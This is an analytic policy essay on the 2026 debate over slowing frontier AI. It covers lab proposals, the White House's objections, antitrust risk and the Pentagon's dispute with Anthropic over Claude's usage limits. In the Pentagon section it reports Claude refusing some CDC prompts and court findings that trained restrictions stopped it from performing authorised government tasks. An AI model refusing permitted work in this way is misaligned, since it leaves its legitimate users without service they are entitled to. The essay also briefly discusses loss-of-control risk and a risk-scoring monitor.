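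Amodei published his essay a few hours before Altman and Brockman published theirs. All three would let labs advance past certain capability levels only with better safeguards, and none of them calls for a halt. They differ mainly on who decides. Amodei would give the decision to a government agency backed by law, while Altman and Brockman want the labs to share standards and give governments no specific role. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

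OpenAI was probably not retreating from regulation, since it had said in September that voluntary standards should complement government oversight, not replace it. But it has not said which parts of the November plan it would want Congress to make compulsory, and until it does, a lab that disliked the limits could decline to join.

The two essays also take different views of the danger. Amodei's fifth principle lets a company keep building more capable models as long as its safety work keeps up. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. AI capabilities would then need some limit relative to people's even if alignment were solved. This position is stricter in principle than Amodei's, but its enforcement is much weaker. The practical difference may be small, because OpenAI's limit would also rise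 with confidence in safety techniques.

Altman and Brockman propose no waiting period like Amodei's, so under their principles a lab could advance as quickly as it liked until it reached the next threshold. They do name a measure for those thresholds, which Amodei had not done. Unlike him, they don't address state laws, liability or export controls, though OpenAI supports the same three export-control bills as Amodei, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

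Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this commitment includes no test for when it applies. They also say society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how society would take part in an agreement among labs. Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot".

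### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, has endorsed pacing and made his own proposal for an oversight body. Outlook India reported on September 13 that Google DeepMind was not endorsing an industry slowdown. It said the company was researching more advanced AI, including recursive self-improvement, while also building safety controls and running tests in which the evaluators do not know which lab made a model. Both accounts can be true if Hassabis was speaking for himself rather than for Google. Google seems to share one of Amodei's factual premises. Google employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", as quoted by Freedom Bunker.

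Musk replied to Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". Outlook India reads this as support for the argument but not for any specific policy, which seems correct. Unlike Altman, Musk did not promise to admit embedded evaluators. He also did not promise to accept a limit on xAI's rate of progress, or endorse a law. His record is another reason not to read much into the reply. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year. He may have been sincere both times, since a person can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

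Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied on September 15 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He accepts that a model can be too risky to release on schedule, but his example suggests that each company can deal with this itself. This approach works only if every capable lab recognises the danger in its own model and is willing to delay its release.

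### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia makes the chips on which most frontier labs train their models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects to the warnings themselves. On the podcast *No Priors* in January 2026, he said that "doomer" accounts of AI by well-respected people had done a lot of damage. He argued that they discourage the investment that would make AI safer and more useful, which is nearly the opposite of the case for pacing. Huang is right that some safety improvements come from building better products, because a more reliable model makes fewer harmful mistakes. But this does little to address the fear that a more capable model could also do more damage if it pursued the wrong goal.

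Huang had already criticised Amodei in June 2025, at the VivaTech conference in Paris. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever claimed this. Huang said developers who want AI to be safe should work in the open, where others can examine what they do, as in medical research.

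Nvidia, like the labs, has a large commercial interest in its own argument. More AI development means more chip sales, and The Business Times reported that one of the bills Anthropic and OpenAI support would ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

### The case from open-weight developers and start-ups

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and adapt the model. Meta has released such models, and Zuckerberg urged lower barriers for them in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Start-ups often build on open models because they can't afford to train their own. Open-weight developers and start-ups both fear that rules written with the largest labs in mind will shut them out, even if unintentionally.

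The simpler part of the argument is that a company with ten employees can't spread the expense of risk reports, audits and lawyers over a large business, as a company with a thousand can. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Brivael Le Pogam complains that rules for labs with "armies of lawyers" let the incumbents shut out newcomers. Amodei and OpenAI reply that their rules would apply only to frontier companies. OpenAI has said that it would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers, and that nobody should use the framework to restrict open models.

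The exemption helps small companies today, but it may not last. Capabilities that only the richest labs can afford this year tend to become cheap. If an agency sets a fixed capability threshold, smaller companies will eventually cross it and face the full cost of compliance just as they become serious competitors. The agency could keep raising the threshold to protect them, but if the threshold marks a real danger, that danger will remain when more companies can produce it.

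Many proposed safety rules assume that a developer still controls its model after release, which open-weight developers do not. Anthropic can watch for misuse of Claude or withdraw a model if a regulator orders it to, while a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. A duty to protect those weights from theft would also make no sense. A rule could therefore ban open models above a certain capability without mentioning them. Businesses and universities that want to run such a model on their own machines would then depend on a few closed companies, which can change their prices or restrict access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outside researchers could not study the model without a lab's permission. This would concentrate power, which is one of the two dangers Altman named.

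The best reply is that the same lack of control makes open release riskier, because a developer can't take back a published model that turns out to help people make biological weapons. This reply is also a problem for OpenAI's promise to leave open models alone. OpenAI wants rules based on capability, and letting anyone download a model doesn't make its capabilities less dangerous. If open models were exempt at every capability level, a lab could avoid the rules by publishing its weights. If the exemption ended at some threshold, open developers would be right that the rules shut them out of the frontier.

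Much therefore depends on where the threshold is and who sets it. Start-ups and open-weight developers could lobby a public agency or challenge its decision in court. They would have fewer ways to challenge an agreement among the largest labs, particularly one based on a measure that OpenAI chose. Altman and Brockman write that the standards must accommodate different technical approaches, but they describe no way for smaller developers to insist on this.

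| Company | Risk claim | Preferred policy | View of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | People could lose control to AI, or power could become concentrated | Mandatory federal rules for the few most capable labs, and capability limits shared among labs | Supports it and has proposed a measure |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk | Hassabis proposes an oversight body | Hassabis supports it; Outlook India reported in September that the company did not endorse a slowdown |
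| xAI | Musk agrees with Amodei | None set out in Musk's reply | Musk supports it but has made no specific commitment |
| Meta | Some models are too risky to release on schedule | Each company delays its own models when necessary; lower barriers for open models | Zuckerberg considers an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary |
| Nvidia | Huang considers the "doomer" warnings harmful | Open development and continued investment | Huang's argument runs against it, since he expects investment to make AI safer |

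## The White House case against slowing down

On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, reporters asked President Trump about it at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins", Stanciuc reports. He acknowledged that guardrails were possible, and senior officials had been meeting almost daily to discuss them, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). But he called the people who raised the subject "negative forces" who talked about "things that won't happen".

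Trump was harsher the next day, posting that AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He then phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was speaking at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and repeated the word. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026).

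The hoax claim is the weakest part of the administration's case, and most of the rest does not depend on it. Someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still think that slowing American labs is a bad response. Trump has not set out the administration's case in one place, so a reader has to piece it together from his posts, serving officials and David Sacks.

In 2025, Sacks spoke as the White House's AI adviser. By September 13, 2026, he had left that job and was co-chair of the president's outside council of science advisers, according to *動機不純*, a Chinese-language news report from 世界新聞網. His posts that month were therefore not statements of government policy, though a serving official repeated his main argument within a week.

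### What the lead is worth

The reasoning behind Trump's slogan is roughly that AI speeds up research, including research on weapons and on AI itself, so a country with a lead can use it to extend that lead. The television commentator Bill O'Reilly said Trump believes China would "weaponize" AI and "dominate the world", according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). This is O'Reilly's interpretation of Trump's view, not a statement of policy.

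Sacks made a more commercial argument in June 2025, while he was in office. In FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China*, he says technology companies win by getting their products adopted so widely that they become the standard. He would count it as a victory if American technology made up, say, 80% of the world's computing power in five years.

Amodei shares the fear of a Chinese lead, but Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the leader must be ahead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Finally, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those factors.

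The last question is awkward for Trump too. His argument requires AI to be powerful enough that the winner takes everything, yet so easy to control that the risk of losing control is a hoax. Both could be true, since nuclear weapons changed the balance of power without having goals of their own. But he has given no reason to think that AI will stay without goals. Sacks's commercial argument avoids the problem, because market share is worth having even if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. In that case, though, a delay of a few months would matter much less.

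### Whether China would slow down too

In a September 13 post on X, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, Sacks wrote that China was "very unlikely to join a global agreement, as you know". Trump said the next day that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI. If they are right, an American slowdown could give away the lead without removing the danger, because a Chinese lab would build the same system later.

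Beijing's hostile reaction to Amodei's September essay seemed to support the White House case, but China could reject that essay's package and still accept a different one. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the essay also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing won't sign anything that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

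The administration is also open to talks with China. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said on Fox News on September 20 that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential and could be productive, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese report citing Business Insider. However, agreeing to avoid accidents is much easier than agreeing to slow down, because it doesn't require either country to give up progress it wants.

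Amodei accepts that China limits what the United States can do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Much of his disagreement with Trump about China is therefore about whether the United States can slow down by months without falling behind.

### The size of the lead

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its labs could not build on the work of American ones. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use methods that American labs have already paid to discover. They also benefit from published research and espionage.

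On some measures the countries look closer. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only about 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to VOV's Vietnamese report *AI sẽ chốt ai thắng ai trong cạnh tranh chiến lược*. Converting that percentage into months requires knowing how quickly scores are rising.

The difference in chip production is far larger. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips this year, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111 times as large, but this exaggerates the difference in what labs can use, because Chinese companies also rent foreign data centres and obtain American chips.

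Amodei's reply to Trump is that export controls can enlarge the lead and so allow more time for safety work. There is some evidence that controls enlarge the lead. A Tencent vice-president said in May 2025 that tighter controls would widen the gap in AI adoption in the short term, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, cites a Reuters report that renewed controls on chips and distillation slowed Chinese progress within weeks, though that is a short time in which to establish such an effect.

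ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would also set the United States back less than people expect. Each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before. A lab whose computing power normally quadruples every year would lose only about six months of growth if it gave up half of that power. Chinese labs also learn from American models after they are released. If American labs held each finished model back for another six months, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

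But as ChinaTalk points out, holding back finished models is not pacing, because the labs would keep improving them in private. Amodei's waiting period restricts how labs do research, and ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose part of its lead under restrictions of that kind, though probably not all of it. This weakens Trump's argument without refuting it, because losing part of the lead still matters and these estimates are uncertain enough that a cautious president might not want to rely on them.

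The argument is harder to reconcile with the administration's own chip policy. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China. H200 sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, and the Chinese military could not use the chips, IBTimes UK reports. That same week Sacks, still in office, defended a single federal rulebook for AI by arguing that state laws would let China "race ahead", according to BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025).

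Sacks's argument about market share gives a reason to sell chips abroad, but in June 2025 he had also said he didn't want advanced chips going to adversaries. If the lead in AI really decides who dominates the world, selling China advanced chips, which its labs say they lack most, is a strange policy. On December 2, 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington as still choosing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the export controls.

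Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better. If so, no estimate of the U.S. lead over China could justify slowing down.

### Existing powers and the "DMV for AI"

Trump wrote on September 14 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (quoted in Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*). Kratsios also said the government had enough tools and had used them before. Sacks argued that a company whose product enabled a truly damaging cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims under existing law, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had ordinary business reasons to become more careful after the Hugging Face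 incident.

This argument is good for harms that give someone a reason to sue, but less convincing for near misses. The Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, as Amodei concedes, so liability law put little pressure on OpenAI even though the incident was a serious warning. Liability also cannot fully deter a disaster that would cost more than the company could pay. On regulatory power, Garekar notes that the government had to use export-control law against two Anthropic models in June because there was no AI-specific safety law. Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", but that would not help if voters elected a different kind of president.

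Sacks's most practical objection is to requiring approval before models are released. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis, for a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. He said its independence was a "total fig leaf" for a government agency, and called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that models would wait in line to be tested, that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve new products, and that China would win.

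This worry is more serious for AI than for aircraft because AI develops faster. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026). He was arguing for binding law, but his point also supports Sacks's argument. If a lab finished a model every eight weeks and approval took sixteen, its customers would always be two generations behind. If labs submitted models faster than the agency could test them, the wait would keep growing.

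Much of this objection depends on the agency's capacity. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a well-funded agency might keep up with them. Congress could also set a deadline after which a company may release its model, but an understaffed agency would then let models through without examining them properly. With CAISI's current budget, either delays or inadequate reviews are likely. The objection is much weaker against embedded evaluators, who can do much of their work before a model is finished.

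### Investment and data centres

In June 2025 Sacks said that "fear-mongering" and a climate favourable to regulation could kill AI companies "in the cradle". He cited a claim that state legislatures were considering 1,000 AI bills, and doubted that the United States would have come to dominate the internet if it had regulated it out of fear. On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

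Some evidence supports the White House case. Stocks slipped that morning because a slower AI build-out would reduce demand for chips and building materials, ABC News reports. Investors and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were delighted with the administration's hands-off policy, according to the Associated Press. But one morning's trading is weak evidence about long-term investment, and investors who correctly predict their profits can still misjudge the risk.

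Lab warnings are only one cause of public unease. 凤凰网 reports that more than half of respondents to a Pew survey published in August were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that job losses were among their main worries. People who fear for their jobs may not feel better if AI companies stop talking about extinction.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. A rule might bankrupt small companies and protect large ones, but the same rule seems unlikely to both ruin Anthropic and secure its position.

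### Why the labs say they need permission

In his September 13 post, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and pace the frontier, because their companies were the frontier. He said he would support them if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but added, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He also rejected replacing product liability with a regulatory approval process. A week later Kratsios, a serving official, made the same main point, saying that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without anyone forcing it to.

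Both men are right about a company that acts alone. Anthropic needed no permission to postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay that Amodei announced on November 30 and called "very substantial" in so close a race. A lab that slows down alone may therefore lose its place while the rest of the industry keeps moving. If two labs both prefer to slow down but each fears the other won't, they need an agreement.

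Competition law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that enforcers or private plaintiffs could describe pacing as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing exemptions, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection, and good intentions would not remove the risk.

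Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let labs coordinate on safety. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies asked whether it would strengthen the largest companies. The labs can't count on sympathetic enforcement either. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers. He has publicly described the labs' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to *Incumbent Advantage* in AI Central, a newsletter critical of the labs.

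Sacks describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. This makes the suspicion of a cartel more reasonable, because an agreement between two dominant companies could do a lot of damage to competition. But it also makes coordination more important, since each company would gain directly from the other's restraint. The description also soon became outdated. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google is at the frontier too, a slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would not be enough.

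A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because each company would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with its rivals. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, opposes the idea and quotes Amodei calling regulation of all American frontier companies the "most effective method" of pacing. Sacks rejects both a waiver and an approval process, and would leave the labs free to slow down separately, as they already were.

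### The campaign against Amodei

In the week of September 21, a memo attacking effective altruism began circulating in the White House. The movement tries to find the most beneficial ways to use money and careers. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained the memo and reported on September 24, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that Trump's allies were making Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". A political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House wrote the memo, so it isn't an official document.

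The memo claims that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. It also names his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, whose husband once led a philanthropy dedicated to AI safety. It calls these ties "The Anthropic knot". Much of the rest concerns abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, which the memo does not directly connect to Amodei. An unnamed senior official told Axios that White House officials had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

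Amodei says he is not a member of the effective altruism movement, and his sister said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term. Critics have reason to ask about personal and financial ties between a lab and the people who might evaluate it. But the memo does not address the claim about risk. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also called for slower development, and their views are harder to attribute to Amodei's friends and relatives. Hostility to effective altruism also extends beyond Trump's supporters. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Axios that the movement's beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

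### After the midterms

Trump's position became harder to defend politically during the autumn. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling it, according to IBTimes UK. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). The Business Times reported that the result had made safety legislation more likely.

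The White House did not change course after the essays of November 30. On December 3 it met with the companies that had signed its voluntary accord and set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

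O'Reilly said he would be surprised if Trump vetoed a law regulating AI, though Trump has not ruled out a veto. If he did veto one, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him, so the bill's supporters would have to win over many Republicans.

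## The Pentagon's case against limits set by a supplier

David Sacks and Michael Kratsios told the labs that they needed nobody's permission to restrain themselves. Anthropic had done so in its Pentagon work by forbidding two uses of Claude, and the Pentagon treated this as an intrusion on its authority. The Pentagon argues that decisions about the use of force belong with officials who answer to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut his budget, but neither has comparable power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In its view, a supplier may turn down military work, but if it accepts the work, it may not rule out lawful operations.

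Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He adds that a supplier's power to withhold or attach conditions to a critical technology puts operations at risk even if the supplier never intends sabotage.

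The argument is easier to appreciate with limits other than Anthropic's. Suppose a supplier's directors opposed American support for Taiwan and forbade using their model to defend the island. Many people who like Anthropic's two limits would not want those directors to have a say, though they would have as much of a mandate as Amodei.

Amodei accepts much of this. On February 26 he wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, according to Judge Rita Lin's August order in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). The two sides therefore disagree about whether refusing to supply a tool for two purposes amounts to a veto. The Pentagon could still pursue both purposes with another company's model, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If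 he was right, Anthropic could make an operation less convenient but could not forbid it. "Veto" fits better if the military couldn't replace Claude quickly, and replacing it took until the autumn.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9

In January Hegseth turned the principle into a purchasing rule. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Officials had been demanding nearly the same term from Anthropic since the fall, and Anthropic was already resisting when the memorandum extended the demand to all suppliers.

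Hegseth put this rule in the same paragraph as a ban on models with "ideological 'tuning'", under a heading that dismisses "Utopian Idealism". Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, however, was mainly an engineering judgement rather than an ideological one. Hegseth answers that objection elsewhere in the memorandum, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He claims only that delay is worse, not that the models are reliable. This is plausible for planning and logistics, where a person can catch a model's mistake before it does much harm, but less plausible for a weapon that fires without human approval.

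The memorandum also shows that some of the work the Pentagon wanted done was close to what Anthropic prohibited. One of Hegseth's seven priority projects would build AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. A person might still approve each strike. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either forbidden purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

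If that assurance was reliable, the limits barely constrained the Pentagon, and Anthropic would have lost little by giving them up. Presumably both sides were thinking about later years. A contract binds the department for as long as it runs, even after today's officials leave, whereas their statement of intent does not bind their successors. The Pentagon did not want to give up an option it might need in an unforeseen war.

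### The negotiation

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one and by January 2026 allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

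The Pentagon's security officials granted Anthropic its Top Secret clearance without treating the two restrictions as a danger. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, also authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified cloud work. The federal district court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

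When officials asked for the "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language between December 4 and March 4. The emails became public on June 30. They show a fight about limits on use and not about access to Claude, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, puts it. They also add detail to Amodei's objections to the two uses:

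- Lethal autonomous warfare: the problem was reliability, considering what a mistake might cost. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion of September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas describes what such a use could involve. Claude would identify a military target, determine that the criteria for an attack had been met, and launch the strike.
- Mass surveillance of Americans: Anthropic believed that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended, which is a worry about reliability as well as rights.

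On January 15 Amodei assured Michael that Anthropic had based its proposals on what it knew about its models' failures and was not questioning how the Pentagon ran its operations. But Anthropic also appealed to its founding purpose, which made it harder for the Pentagon to treat the limits as temporary technical advice.

Both sides meanwhile argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and press reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth backed his three-day deadline with two threats. If Anthropic refused the clause, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production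 Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defense, and take Claude without the restrictions. Only the second threat, if carried out, would have given the Pentagon the unrestricted model it wanted.

Amodei replied on February 26 that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the 5 p.m. deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later.

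The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Amodei then said publicly that the two sides had been having productive conversations about how to work together within "our two narrow exceptions". Michael responded on X that there was no active negotiation, Fortune (2026) reported on March 6. His email suggests he thought the right wording could settle the matter, though it doesn't show which side had moved. If the Pentagon's principle was to accept no limits at all from a supplier, the two sides would have had little to draft unless Anthropic was giving way.

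### Contract terms and trained refusals

Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon were promises the customer made by contract, with no technical limit to enforce them by making the model refuse or fail. Once Anthropic had handed a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it could not alter the model, shut it down or read users' prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

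If a Pentagon office had used Claude for forbidden surveillance, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. It could then have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next model. It could not have stopped Claude in the middle of an operation, as Michael warned it might in his March 2 memorandum.

Training is different because a model that learns to refuse a task will keep refusing it after delivery. Michael argued in a CNBC interview that policy preferences inside a model could make military equipment ineffective, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. His argument has some merit, since Katsas found that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

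The government's lawyers in California relied on an incident from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Nobody had meant any harm, so the incident supports Thayer's point that a supplier can obstruct its customer without sabotage. It is weaker evidence about the Pentagon, which had a model built for its needs. Still, soldiers under fire can't wait for a correction the way a public health agency usually can.

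The two courts' findings about Anthropic's technical powers are compatible, because the company cannot change a model it has already delivered but decides how to train the next one. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised.

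The department and its cloud providers test every new model before they approve it. These tests would probably catch a model that refused to help plan any strike, but they might miss one that refused only in rare circumstances. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which makes rare refusals harder to catch because testers have more models to examine and less time for each.

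But this worry applies to every lab, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. An "all lawful uses" clause also would not remove a refusal a model had learned. It would give the Pentagon grounds to demand a correction, but somebody would still have to find the fault and train a new version.

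### What "lawful" leaves open

In September Michael said the Pentagon must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". He suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin explains Amodei's refusal by saying that American law permits domestic surveillance. That claim is too broad, since the Constitution and several statutes forbid much of it, but the law leaves gaps.

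In June, Amodei asked Congress to restrict one such practice, agencies' purchase of Americans' data from private companies. Suppose an agency lawfully bought a year of location records for every phone in a city. A team of analysts might be able to follow a few hundred people, but a model could go through all the records and describe each resident's habits, friends and religious observance, possibly without breaking the law at any step. The cost of analysts' time used to give people some protection without legislation.

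The Pentagon's best answer is that Congress should close such gaps if the public wants them closed. Amodei agrees that Congress should act. A statute banning the two uses would largely end the dispute, because "all lawful uses" would no longer include them. Until then, a supplier's refusal is a poor substitute for a law, because it ends with the contract and another company can agree to do the work.

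However, the argument from accountability is weaker for surveillance than for war. Voters usually find out when their country has gone to war and can judge the officials who chose it, but they can't punish anyone for a surveillance programme that is kept secret from them. Congressional committees and courts may know more, but their oversight is a much weaker kind of accountability than the one Hegseth invoked when he wrote that "the American people" would decide the future of the armed forces.

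A lawful attack with an autonomous weapon can still go wrong if the weapon is unreliable. The Pentagon has a better case for making the decision itself here, because it can test the weapon and its own troops bear some of the risk of failure. An aircraft manufacturer tells the air force how much weight a plane can carry and leaves the pilot's commander to decide whether to exceed it. Anthropic could similarly give the Pentagon its evidence about Claude's mistakes. But civilians near the target would also bear some of the risk, and they have no say in the contract or the decision.

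A supplier also can't rely on the department's internal rules for limits that the law doesn't set. Hegseth ordered his AI office to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. He also told Michael's office to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that do not come from a statute. If a rule requiring human approval of strikes existed only as Pentagon policy, officials could relax it without asking Congress, and the newly permitted use would still be lawful.

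### What a commander risks

Michael's memorandum accused Anthropic of wanting "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained the accusation in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. This account rests on Michael's word, and the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

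If Michael is right about the meeting, Anthropic was offering to relax a limit, but in a bad way. A ship's captain might face more incoming drones than the crew could track. A fully autonomous defense might save the ship, but the contract would forbid it unless the captain could reach someone at Anthropic by phone. Under a flat ban, the captain would at least have known before sailing that this defense was unavailable. Anthropic and the Pentagon could also have agreed on exceptions in advance, such as allowing autonomous fire against unmanned weapons attacking a ship.

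In another incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive commented to a Pentagon supplier of operational software about Claude's use in an operation that was already under way. Michael said the executive was questioning a use that the existing terms clearly allowed, and Katsas found that the dispute left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But the California record shows that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

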